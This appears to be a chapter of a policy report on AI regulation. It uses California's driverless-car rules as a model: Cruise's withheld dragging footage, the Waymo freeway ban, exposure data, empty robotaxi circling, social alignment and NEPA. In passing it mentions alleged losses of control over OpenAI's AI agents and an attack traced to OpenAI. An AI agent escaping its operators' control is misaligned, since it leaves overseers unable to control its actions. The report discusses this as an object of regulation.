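California's newer rules fill part of this gap. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that police in San Bruno stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Officers can now send a notice to the manufacturer, which must tell the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the car endangered someone. The DMV can therefore learn of near misses that a police officer sees.

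### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Getting out of traffic is usually the right thing for a disabled car to do, and the DMV's rules ask companies to describe how theirs will do it. In this case it made the injuries worse. (The 2026 rules list "exacerbating injury" among the risks that can cost a company its permit.)

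Cruise staff met DMV and NHTSA officials the next day. According to a review that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, people at the company knew about the dragging by then but did not mention it, relying instead on a video of the crash to show it. The review found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. It blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

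The DMV gave a harsher account, saying that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and the update it filed ten days after the crash.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in all other states, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

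The financial penalties took much longer. In June 2024 the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 settlement. In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was not the only cause.

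For a company like this, the main threat behind a reporting duty was clearly the loss of its permit. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large AI developer that files a misleading incident report risks only a fine. But the fear of losing a permit, like the fear of a lawsuit, also gives a company a reason to leave the worst part of an incident out of its report.

The DMV was also lucky to discover the omission, and a regulator shouldn't have to depend on luck. It had relied on Cruise for the video and the explanation, and found the omission only because a second agency knew more. It has since broadened its rules so that misleading information in any submission, including routine data, can lead to suspension. This raises the penalty for misleading the department but doesn't help officials detect it. To do that, they need the recorder data, witnesses or another agency's copy of the evidence.

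### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo's freeway service began only in 2025. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports incidents in construction zones on 18 May 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

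On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and announced the order six days later. It said the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrective work. The DMV will consider lifting the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

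The cars hit nothing in either incident, so neither met the federal definition of a crash. A regulator with only the General Order would have had no report to act on. The DMV could act on two near misses within a week because Waymo needed the agency's permission to drive on the freeway. It could also choose a narrow remedy that let Waymo's service on city streets continue.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped its freeway service everywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year. The rest of the country in effect relied on California's regulator and Waymo's caution.

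On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall here usually means a software update. One recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, before it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy. The DMV's rules allow it to suspend immediately any car with an open recall of its driving system, so on paper it could have stopped Waymo's whole California fleet.

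NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Together with the freeway incidents, this suggests that regulators should test a company's claim that it has fixed a fault rather than simply file the claim.

### Why crash counts need miles

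Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Fortune reported that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A count of crashes alone could easily suggest that the rate is rising. If crashes triple while miles quadruple, for example, the rate falls by a quarter. Statisticians call the miles *exposure*, meaning the amount of activity in which a crash could have happened.

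NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against ranking companies by the federal crash totals, because companies need not report how many cars they run or how far they drive. The agency adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them. California does collect mileage from the companies it licenses, which makes its crash reports considerably more useful.

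Waymo's figure also has limits. The company chose the comparison, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable and on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported to police. The average also combines many versions of the software, which may have been better or worse than the current one. And since freeway service was new and had stopped for a time in May, most of the miles were probably on city streets. The DMV's finding and Waymo's analysis are compatible, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on those streets and still be dangerous to a road crew at night.

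The analysis is also weaker on deaths than on injuries. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. With so few deaths, chance can greatly affect the count. The RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

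### How far the model fits general-purpose AI

The DMV can write a precise permit, such as one that allows city streets and forbids freeways, because driving is a defined task. A general-purpose model may do tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, and there is no comparable way to mark out where it is safe. The permit method transfers fairly well to an agent with one job, such as balancing a power grid. A regulator could require a human to confirm every command at first, then allow the agent to work alone in one district, and restrict it again if it made a serious mistake.

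Car crashes are also hard to hide because they leave an injured person, a damaged vehicle and often witnesses. Even so, the DMV took more than a week to get the full video of the Cruise collision. Outsiders took four months to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. AI regulators would depend more heavily on companies' own accounts and have fewer ways to catch omissions. Using NHTSA's broad definition of notice in AI laws would help a little, because an outside researcher's published allegation would then start the reporting period even if the developer had not confirmed it.

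Exposure, which for cars can be measured in miles driven, is the hardest part to copy. The 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI could be alarming or small, depending on how many agents the company ran, for how long and with what access. Without those figures, a laboratory that monitors its agents closely may also look worse than one that barely checks. Developers already log much of this activity, so a law could start by requiring them to report totals along with incidents. The totals would still be hard to compare, because an hour spent summarising documents is not comparable to an hour spent probing a network, whereas two miles on the same street are at least roughly alike.

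Even good exposure data would be of little help in estimating the risk of catastrophes. Minor crashes are frequent, and engineers can learn something from them about serious ones, which usually kill a few people at most. An AI model's worst failure might not follow any smaller failures of the same kind that could be counted. Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to measure its injury rate, and it could gather them because no single crash could have been a disaster for a whole city.

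## Driverless cars that circle instead of parking: should a system count costs to outsiders before it acts?

California's permits and crash reports exist mainly to stop driverless cars from hitting people. But even a car that drives safely can burden others in a city. Where parking is expensive, its owner may save money by letting it drive around empty until someone needs it, which slows down everyone else on those streets. This injures nobody and breaks no traffic law, so there is no incident to report. Any law that deals with this would probably have to apply before the car acts, for example by imposing a duty to weigh the effects on other people.

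### Why slow traffic is cheap for an empty car

In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, Millard-Ball (2019) studied how owners of driverless cars would respond to parking fees. After dropping off its passenger, a car could pay to park, drive to a free space elsewhere, go home, or cruise, which means circling until the passenger wants it back.

People rarely circle for long instead of parking, because their time is worth more than the parking fee. They do circle when the wait is short. For example, once drivers collecting someone from an airport had mobile phones, many drove around the terminal until the passenger called. Circling in a driverless car takes up no driver's time, so its cost is mostly electricity and wear.

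Those costs are lowest in bad traffic, because a slow car uses more energy per mile but less per hour, and the hourly cost is what matters to an owner who only needs the car to pass the time. If many empty cars choose the same congested streets, they slow each other down and all save money, forming what Millard-Ball calls "a mobile and very slow-moving parking lot". The cars could do this without communicating if each turned onto the slowest street at every junction.

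### The San Francisco simulation

Millard-Ball analyzed 86,453 car trips to or from downtown San Francisco on a typical weekday in 2015, using data from the county's transport model. Drivers paid for parking on about 61% of these trips, at an average of $2.94 an hour. For each trip, he calculated the cost of the four options and assumed that the owner would choose the cheapest.

For example, a typical street with free parking is 5.6 km from the Ferry Building, and driving an electric car there and back would cost $1.46. That is good value for a whole day, but circling costs less for a stay of under about three hours.

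The cost of circling depends on speed, so he ran a traffic simulation in which up to 7,500 empty cars entered downtown and looked for the slowest streets. With 4,000 cars, less than 15% of the number that park downtown at the busiest time, the empty cars slowed to below 2 km an hour. At that speed, an electric car costs $0.48 an hour to run.

| Cheapest option (electric cars) | Share of trips | Average cost per hour | Extra driving per trip |
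|---|---|---|---|
| Park as before, almost always free | 39.4% | $0.00 | None |
| Drive to a free street space | 12.7% | $0.22 | 10.3 km |
| Return home | 7.9% | $0.20 | 5.0 km |
| Circle | 39.9% | $0.48 | 2.7 km |

The average cost of parking would fall from $4.66 per trip to $0.48, and cheaper parking would attract more cars. Millard-Ball used a standard estimate of how drivers respond to parking prices, an elasticity of −0.3, which gives

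(4.66 / 0.48)^0.3 ≈ 1.98

or 98% more trips. The extra driving in the table adds another 8%, for a total increase of 106%. Most of the increase therefore comes from people who would otherwise have travelled another way or not at all. Circling itself adds few kilometres because the cars barely move, but they block the street while they do it.

The increase in total driving is fairly robust, but the gridlock depends on how fast the empty cars travel. With other assumptions about prices and speeds, driving still rises by between 62% and 152%. If the empty cars travel at 14 km an hour, the measured average on main downtown streets, circling costs $1.98 an hour and only 6% of them circle. Most of the others go to free street spaces instead, and congestion is much lower.

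Millard-Ball calls his results an illustration, not a prediction. He left out changes in parking prices, limits on road capacity and any response from the city. He also assumed that most people would own their driverless cars, but nearly all of those now on the road belong to taxi fleets. A review of 26 studies estimated that total driving would likely rise by about 6%, according to an article quoted in Off the Kuff's *On autonomous vehicles and traffic*. This estimate does not conflict with Millard-Ball's results, because parking is free in most places and owners there have no reason to avoid it.

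### What robotaxis do between rides

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses Waymo's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86 million miles. The cars had a passenger for only about 54% of those miles. The share rose from 36% in the first month but levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025.

Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next customer. Human drivers for Uber and Lyft also drive empty for a large part of the day. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) reports a comparison by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans. Waymo's cars in California drove 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, against 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. At those rates, replacing Uber and Lyft with Waymo would mean about 15% more driving for the same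 rides. The California cars were parked for about 58% of their empty time. If Waymo's cars in New York were parked for only 25% of theirs, the researchers estimated, they would add roughly 62,000 more miles of driving a day.

Waymo objected that the share of miles its cars drive empty is falling and that New York's whole taxi fleet could not switch to its cars. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), one of its policy managers also disputed the comparison between the two places, arguing that cars in a dense city have a shorter drive to the next customer. The manager added that Waymo pays for every empty mile, while Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. In a model that Waymo commissioned from two universities, letting cars wait at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60%.

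Waymo has a good reason to avoid empty miles, and these figures don't show its cars seeking out traffic jams. But a car creeping along at 2 km an hour adds very few miles, so that incentive gives Waymo little reason to avoid crawling. If kerb space became expensive or scarce, a fleet could fill a street with slow-moving cars and still keep its mileage low.

### A worked example

Suppose that parking costs $4 an hour, circling costs the owner $0.50 an hour, and each hour of circling costs everyone else $10 in delay and pollution. The first two figures are close to Millard-Ball's, and the $10 is an assumption. Let *w* be the weight that the car's software gives to a dollar of other people's costs, compared with a dollar of its owner's. The car circles if

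0.50 + 10w < 4

which is true whenever *w* is below 0.35. Software that ignores outsiders has a weight of zero, so the car circles. Software that counts their costs in full has a weight of 1, so the car parks.

A charge on circling works the same way. If the city charges more than $3.50 an hour, circling costs the owner more than $4 an hour in total, so the car parks even if its software doesn't count costs to other people.

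| Rule | Cost of an hour's circling in the software's calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | Circles |
| Weight of 0.2 | $2.50 | Circles |
| Weight of 0.5 | $5.50 | Parks |
| Charge of $3 an hour | $3.50 | Circles |
| Charge of $4 an hour | $4.50 | Parks |

If 4,000 cars circle, their owners together save $14,000 an hour and everyone else loses $40,000. A reporting duty would do almost nothing to reduce that loss. The federal order on driverless cars covers crashes, not circling. If a law required a report for every hour of circling, the city would receive thousands of notices about cars that had obeyed every rule. Monthly totals would be more useful, but they would still arrive after the traffic jams.

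Lawsuits would not help either. If the $10 falls on 500 people, each of them loses two cents, and nobody sues over two cents.

A company required to weigh costs to outsiders could still give the $10 a weight of 0.2 and leave its cars circling. To change the result, the law would have to set a minimum weight, or the public would have to see the company's choice and object.

### Direct and social alignment

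*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines two terms that are useful for describing what is wrong with the circling car. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how this affects others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected.

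They give the example of a developer whose recommendation system keeps users engaged but also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows about it and carries on, the system has failed at social alignment. The circling car is like the second case. It does exactly what its owner wants at the lowest price, so better engineering would only help it find traffic jams, where circling slowly costs less.

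For social alignment, Korinek and Balwit require only a balance of benefits and costs that society would choose, which can include some harm to outsiders. If the only free parking space were an hour away, for example, circling for ten minutes might be best for everyone.

The law could place the duty to count costs to outsiders on the operator or on the system. It could require a taxi company to study congestion when it designs its dispatch software, or it could require the software to give those costs a minimum weight each time it sends a car somewhere. Korinek and Balwit favour adding rules for the system itself when its operator ignores social norms or cannot fully control it. Such rules can also be easier to check. Korinek and Balwit point out that bias in lending is easier to establish when an algorithm makes the decisions than it was when individual loan officers did. Similarly, a regulator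 could run dispatch software through a thousand sample situations and count how often it made cars circle.

### The argument for a duty to weigh

The argument applies to more than cars, and it can be set out in steps.

1. Some costs of an AI system's actions fall on outsiders, and are so diffuse that no single action causes anything worth reporting or suing over.
2. These costs are often hard to trace afterwards. A traffic jam has many causes, and NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, notes that city staff rarely have the data to see what robotaxis do to congestion.
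3. Some of the effects are irreversible.
4. Identical systems repeat the same choice. A cost that is trivial for one car becomes large when thousands of cars run the same software.
5. Reporting duties and liability therefore return little of the cost to the company, and may do so too late.
6. The company can examine the effect once, while designing the system, before thousands of copies act on the design.
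7. So the law should require companies to identify such effects and weigh them before their systems act.

The repetition in step 4 is the main difference between this and an ordinary nuisance. One car on an empty street delays nobody, so software that considers only its own car might reasonably put the cost near zero. Every other car's software would reach the same answer, and the street would fill up. The company therefore has to estimate the cost of its whole fleet following the rule. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, make a similar point about prompts to a language model, each of which may have a near-negligible environmental impact while the total is large.

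The argument from irreversibility is weak for congestion, which usually clears by the evening, but stronger for environmental harm. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study published by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe harms to climate, biodiversity and fresh water that may arise as AI becomes part of industries such as farming and oil. They warn that some of these harms may be irreversible, and want companies to assess them before releasing a model or deploying it on a large scale. The assessment would also test whether the social benefits justified the environmental harm. Their evidence, a literature review and six interviews, illustrates how such harms could happen but does not show how common they are.

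The argument makes a stronger case against relying on reports than for requiring a system to weigh costs to outsiders before it acts, because steps 1 to 5 would equally support a ban on circling or a charge for it. Whether the duty to weigh costs is the best choice depends on how well those alternatives work.

### What a system does and the energy it takes to run

Much of the debate about AI and the environment concerns the electricity and water that data centres use, rather than effects such as congestion. Kunkel and colleagues distinguish AI as an object, which has a footprint of its own, from the applications of AI, which change what people and industries do. The electricity that runs a driverless car's computer belongs in the first category, and congestion from cars circling belongs in the second.

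The way an AI system is used can affect the environment far more than its own footprint does. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AI and digital tools could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%. Cheaper production can increase demand, and measuring the AI system's electricity use would miss the resulting emissions. The Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) gives the example of smarter logistics, which reduces the emissions from each delivery but leads people to order more. It describes a proposal called "Earth alignment", under which governments would label AI systems as high or unacceptable risk if they clearly threaten the planet's stability.

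The energy used to run AI gets more attention partly because it is easier to measure. *Artificial intelligence, the earth system, and the law* (du Toit, 2025) argues that AI regulation neglects environmental harm. The paper concentrates on energy, carbon and water because data on them is the most readily available. Şimşek's *Information is Physical* proposes an environmental and health assessment before anyone builds a data centre. These proposals are reasonable but would not affect the circling car, which is cheap to run because it uses so little energy per hour.

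A utility already meters a data centre's electricity and can bill for it, so a tax or tariff is fairly straightforward. Nobody meters the delay an empty car causes or the extra oil a drilling model makes profitable, so the case for weighing effects in advance is stronger for what AI systems do than for the power they consume.

### Why not simply charge for the harm?

Many economists would say that a duty to weigh effects on outsiders is unnecessary because taxes and pollution laws apply to an activity whoever performs it. A limit on the waste a factory releases into a river is the same whether a manager or an AI agent runs the plant. A road charge likewise applies to both human drivers and driverless cars. It also raises money and doesn't require anyone to inspect a car's software.

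Millard-Ball recommends charges and doubts that a ban on circling would work, although Los Angeles and other cities have long prohibited drivers from passing the same point repeatedly on certain streets. Driverless cars could follow a complicated route instead of a circle, and an official could not easily tell a waiting car from one on an errand. He proposes one charge for time on the street, whether the car is parked or moving, and another for distance or energy. With parking at $4 an hour, a time charge of $3.52 would remove the saving from circling. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, also argues that carefully designed rules on external effects can deal with congestion and pollution without distorting how people choose to travel.

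Cities usually have no charge that reflects the costs circling cars impose on others. London, Singapore, Stockholm and New York charge for driving in the centre, but few other large cities do. An electric robotaxi also pays no petrol tax and may pay nothing for parking, as the title of the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* suggests.

New charges can also miss the costs that circling imposes on outsiders. Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026) describes a bill in Washington, D.C., that would tax driverless taxis 15 cents a mile. For a car creeping at 2 km an hour, the tax would be about 19 cents an hour. That would raise the hourly cost of circling from $0.48 to $0.67, still far less than parking. For the tax to reach $3.52 an hour, the rate would have to be about $2.83 a mile, which would add $28 to an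 ordinary ten-mile ride. The legislature has to charge for time on the street instead, so it has to understand the problem before it sets the charge.

Laws that apply to everyone can also have gaps that did not matter until AI made an activity cheap. Korinek and Balwit note that when watching someone took a team of people, governments did it rarely, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. Similarly, cities had little need to charge cars for circling while each one needed a driver. A duty to weigh costs to outsiders could cover such effects before anyone had written a specific rule.

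Even so, a charge is better where a government can set one properly. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that companies already know how to pay taxes and governments know how to audit them. They see taxes as a complement to other rules, because some harms are hard to measure, companies can move to avoid paying, and violations of rights such as privacy may be unsuitable for pricing. Kunkel and colleagues add that carbon prices have been too low to change how companies use AI.

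If a city already charges cars for the full harm that circling does to outsiders, a duty to weigh that harm would count it twice. Suppose the charge is $10 an hour and parking costs $15. Circling costs $10.50, including the harm to outsiders, so it is the better choice for society. But software that added another $10 for outsiders would put the cost at $20.50 and park the car. A sensible duty would therefore apply only to costs that no charge or pollution law already covers.

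Direct limits are also an option. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that the Washington bill would now cap the number of driverless cars at 800 across all companies. A cap is easy to enforce, but it limits useful rides as much as empty driving. Requiring cars to park between rides is more precise and might not hurt the companies. Fakhrmoosavi et al. (2023) describe a model of San Francisco in which making ordinary ride-hailing cars park raised passenger demand by 5.3% and revenue by 22%. Such a rule needs enough parking spaces and a limit on how long a car may drive empty before it counts as circling.

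### Measuring the effects and choosing the weights

The $10 in the worked example is invented, and a real figure would vary with the street, the hour and the number of other cars. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how to quantify the wider environmental risks. If nobody can measure an effect, a duty to weigh it may produce only guesswork. (Researchers have tried to make agents measure their own side effects, with mixed results that a later section describes.)

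But a company often needs only a rough figure. If its software counts other people's costs in full, the car should park whenever those costs exceed $3.50 an hour. An estimate of $5 to $20 is very imprecise, but the car should park at any value in that range. A range of $1 to $20 would not settle whether to park, so the company would need better data or a simple rule of thumb. No dispatch software could work out the least measurable effects, such as whether cheaper deliveries lead a whole country to buy more. Those belong in a study by the company or the government, if anywhere.

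Even if a system could measure costs to outsiders perfectly, someone would still have to choose how much weight to give them. An unelected developer that decides how much a cyclist's delay matters compared with its customer's money is making a political decision. Korinek and Balwit write that a perfect altruist who ran an AI system could in theory achieve social alignment, but that if the altruist misread society's preferences, or those preferences changed, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". They also cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can combine everyone's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking unless one person decides.

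Larger schemes would require broader judgements about which uses of AI matter most. Şimşek discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker to rank uses of AI by social value and cap their energy use accordingly. Medicine would rank high and entertainment low. Hacker concedes that such rankings are contestable. For example, a lonely person who spends the evening with a video game might object to ranking entertainment low.

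One answer is that a developer cannot avoid choosing a weight, because software that ignores outsiders gives them a weight of zero, which nobody voted for either. Korinek and Balwit also point out that people can agree on some choices without agreeing on a complete ranking. In the worked example, everyone who thinks the weight should be above 0.35 wants the car to park, whether they think outsiders' costs should count half as much as the owner's or equally.

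Where people do disagree about the result, a public body should set the value and publish it. Transport departments already put official values on travellers' time when they decide whether to build a road, and a city could require fleets to use the same figures. This largely answers the objection about legitimacy, but it makes the duty much more like a preventive limit, since the company no longer decides how much the harm matters.

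Lawmakers would also have to decide which effects count. When a company improves its product, its competitors lose customers, and Korinek and Balwit note that society generally accepts this kind of harm. A duty to weigh every harm to outsiders would discourage ordinary competition. Benefits to outsiders should also count. Reason cites Waymo's own finding that its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did on comparable roads. If that is right, a rule that kept the cars off the street to reduce congestion could lead to more pedestrian injuries.

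### Loyalty to the user

The owner paid for the car and may reasonably expect it to act in their interest. In Millard-Ball's data, the average stay downtown was 3.6 hours, so at the prices in the worked example, parking would cost the owner $12.60 more per trip than circling. An owner who discovered that the software had spent this money to benefit strangers might feel cheated. The worry is greater for AI agents that handle someone's finances or legal affairs, because people will not delegate to a system they suspect of working for someone else.

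However, loyalty has always had limits. A chauffeur works for the passenger but may not block an ambulance to save a parking fee. Korinek and Balwit observe that existing laws on people already extend to the systems they operate, so a civilian may not program a robot to kill someone. Cases are difficult when the harm is lawful and small, and then it matters whether the user knows what the system will do. A company could state in advance that its cars park when a space is available, and let customers decide whether to buy one. This differs from software that secretly spends the owner's money to save other people time.

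Users may also gain from the rule as a group. The owners of the 4,000 circling cars together save $14,000 an hour, but many of them also travel downtown and get stuck in the traffic. If they bear more than 35% of the $40,000 in delay and pollution, they would be better off on average if every car parked. No owner can achieve this alone, because an owner whose car parks pays $4 and still gets stuck in the traffic caused by the others.

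The case for requiring a system to give harm to outsiders a minimum weight is weaker when people disagree about whether the harm is serious. An AI agent that books travel should probably not hide the cheapest flight because of its emissions. It could instead show the emissions next to the price and let the user decide. This would respect both the user and the people affected, though it would change fewer decisions than a minimum weight would.

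### Rivals that ignore outsiders

A company that counts costs to outsiders also risks losing business to one that does not. Suppose a taxi company has 1,000 cars that each wait four hours a day. Parking them would cost $14,000 a day more than letting them circle, or about $5 million a year. A rival that let its cars circle could charge less and take the first company's customers. The streets would end up just as full, and the company that parked its cars would be smaller.

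This is a good reason to bind every company on the same streets by law rather than rely on voluntary promises. Cars are an easy case because the harm happens in a particular place. A fleet cannot serve San Francisco from a country with looser rules, so a city or state with the necessary powers can apply one standard to every fleet there. The standard should also cover human-driven taxis where they cause the same harm, or it would favour the older technology.

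Competition is a much harder problem for AI services that companies can supply from anywhere. Kunkel and colleagues warn that digital companies could avoid environmental charges by moving their work to data centres in other regions, and a duty to weigh costs to outsiders would face the same difficulty. If one country made its developers consider the emissions from helping an oil company drill, the oil company could buy a similar model abroad and drill anyway. The country where the drilling takes place could prevent this by regulating the well itself, whichever model the company used to plan it.

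## Two US environmental laws: studying effects in advance and reporting pollution afterwards

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to consider environmental effects since 1970. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report the pollution they release each year. Neither law prohibits pollution. Researchers have studied both for decades, so there is evidence about what such duties achieve and what they cost.

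### How NEPA works

NEPA applies to "major federal actions" that significantly affect the environment. These include projects an agency builds itself and private projects that need a federal permit, federal money or federal land. Other private projects, including most solar farms, are exempt. Releasing an AI model does not trigger NEPA either if the release needs no federal approval.

The agency first decides how much study an action needs. A *categorical exclusion* covers kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, and takes days or weeks. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a fairly short *environmental assessment*. It can stop there if it finds no significant effect, or if it commits to measures that would make the effect insignificant. Otherwise it must prepare a full *environmental impact statement*. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020)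 estimated that agencies complete about 51,300 reviews a year. Roughly 95% are exclusions and less than 1% are impact statements.

To prepare an impact statement, the agency announces its plan and invites comments. It then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. After a second round of comments, it issues a final statement, responds to the objections and records its decision. Opponents can then ask a federal court to decide whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects. A court that finds the study inadequate can send it back and sometimes halt the project.

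Congress foresaw little of this. Legislators never mentioned court review of the studies when they debated the bill, according to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023). Most of the 423 statements that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 were under 15 pages.

### The ski resort and the deer

A dispute over a ski resort led the Supreme Court to settle how much NEPA requires. In 1978 a developer applied to the Forest Service for a permit to build on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Service studied five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It estimated that development around the resort could reduce the local mule deer herd by 15%. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%. The Service reported both estimates and approved the second-largest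 option, for 8,200 skiers.

An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a plan to reduce the harm before it issued a permit, and that it had to analyse the worst case if it could not get adequate information about the deer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). NEPA would have allowed the Service to approve the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, because the law prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

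In terms of the circling-car example, an agency must estimate the harm to outsiders but may give it no weight. The Court still expected the study to matter, because officials and the public would learn about the harm before the officials had committed themselves. In this case, most of the damage would come from new houses near the resort, whose construction the Forest Service did not control. After reading the statement, the county could restrict wood stoves or keep builders off the deer's winter range.

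The Court contrasted NEPA with laws that limit what an agency may do, such as the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise an endangered species. Mule deer were not endangered, so that law did not protect them.

Federal regulators once required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing, but later replaced this with a requirement to summarize the credible scientific evidence. The Court accepted that the old rule had put too much emphasis on highly speculative harms. Anyone drafting a duty to weigh the effects of frontier AI would also have to choose between these two requirements. The choice would matter more for AI because the outcomes people fear most are unlikely and hard to estimate.

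### Length, time and lawsuits

*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, covers 1,903 impact statements. The median time to complete one fell from 3.6 years for those finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. A few took far longer, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years.

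In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, a report for the nonprofit Clean Air Task Force, found that the median length of statements on energy projects then fell from 260 pages to 212. About 35% still exceeded 300 pages. The limits may not explain the whole decline, since the R Street Institute (2021) reported that the median for all statements had already fallen from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019.

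Most agencies do not track what the studies cost. Ruple and Race cite an estimate of $250,000 to $2 million for a typical impact statement. The Energy Department reported an average of $5.8 million between 2003 and 2012, but a few very expensive statements raised that average. Its environmental assessments averaged $110,000. None of these figures includes the cost of project delays.

Estimates of how often opponents sue over NEPA decisions differ widely. Ruple and Race found that only one decision in 450 went to court. Bennon and Wilson examined 355 large transport and energy projects and found lawsuits against 28% of them. The first figure includes tens of thousands of minor actions that nobody would bother to challenge, while the second covers only projects that needed a full impact statement. The second is more relevant to someone planning a pipeline, and half of the pipelines in that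 study faced lawsuits.

### The charge of delay

Critics say NEPA lets opponents defeat a project by delaying it, even if they lose in court. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* reports that agencies win about 80% of cases over impact statements. Even when they win, the median time from approval to the final ruling is nearly two years. That uncertainty leads lenders to charge more and deters some developers from proposing projects.

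The Institute for Progress's favourite example is Cape Wind, a wind farm planned off the coast of Massachusetts. According to *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, the project's developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but investors and electricity buyers pulled out before the litigation ended. The developer lost $100 million of his own money over 16 years.

Defenders reply that NEPA gets blamed for delays that have other causes. Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, reject the assumption that federal reviews and permits cause most delays and failures. The Center for Progressive Reform likewise says that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause. Official timelines can include time lost because a developer changed the design or ran out of money during the study. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does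 It Take?* (2025) found that almost two-thirds of the solar and wind projects it examined finished their reviews within one to two years.

Ruple and Race also warn that rushing could backfire, because agencies that spend longer on their studies tend to face fewer lawsuits. But agencies also differ in what they approve. The Forest Service, for example, approves logging, which attracts lawsuits however carefully the agency writes its study.

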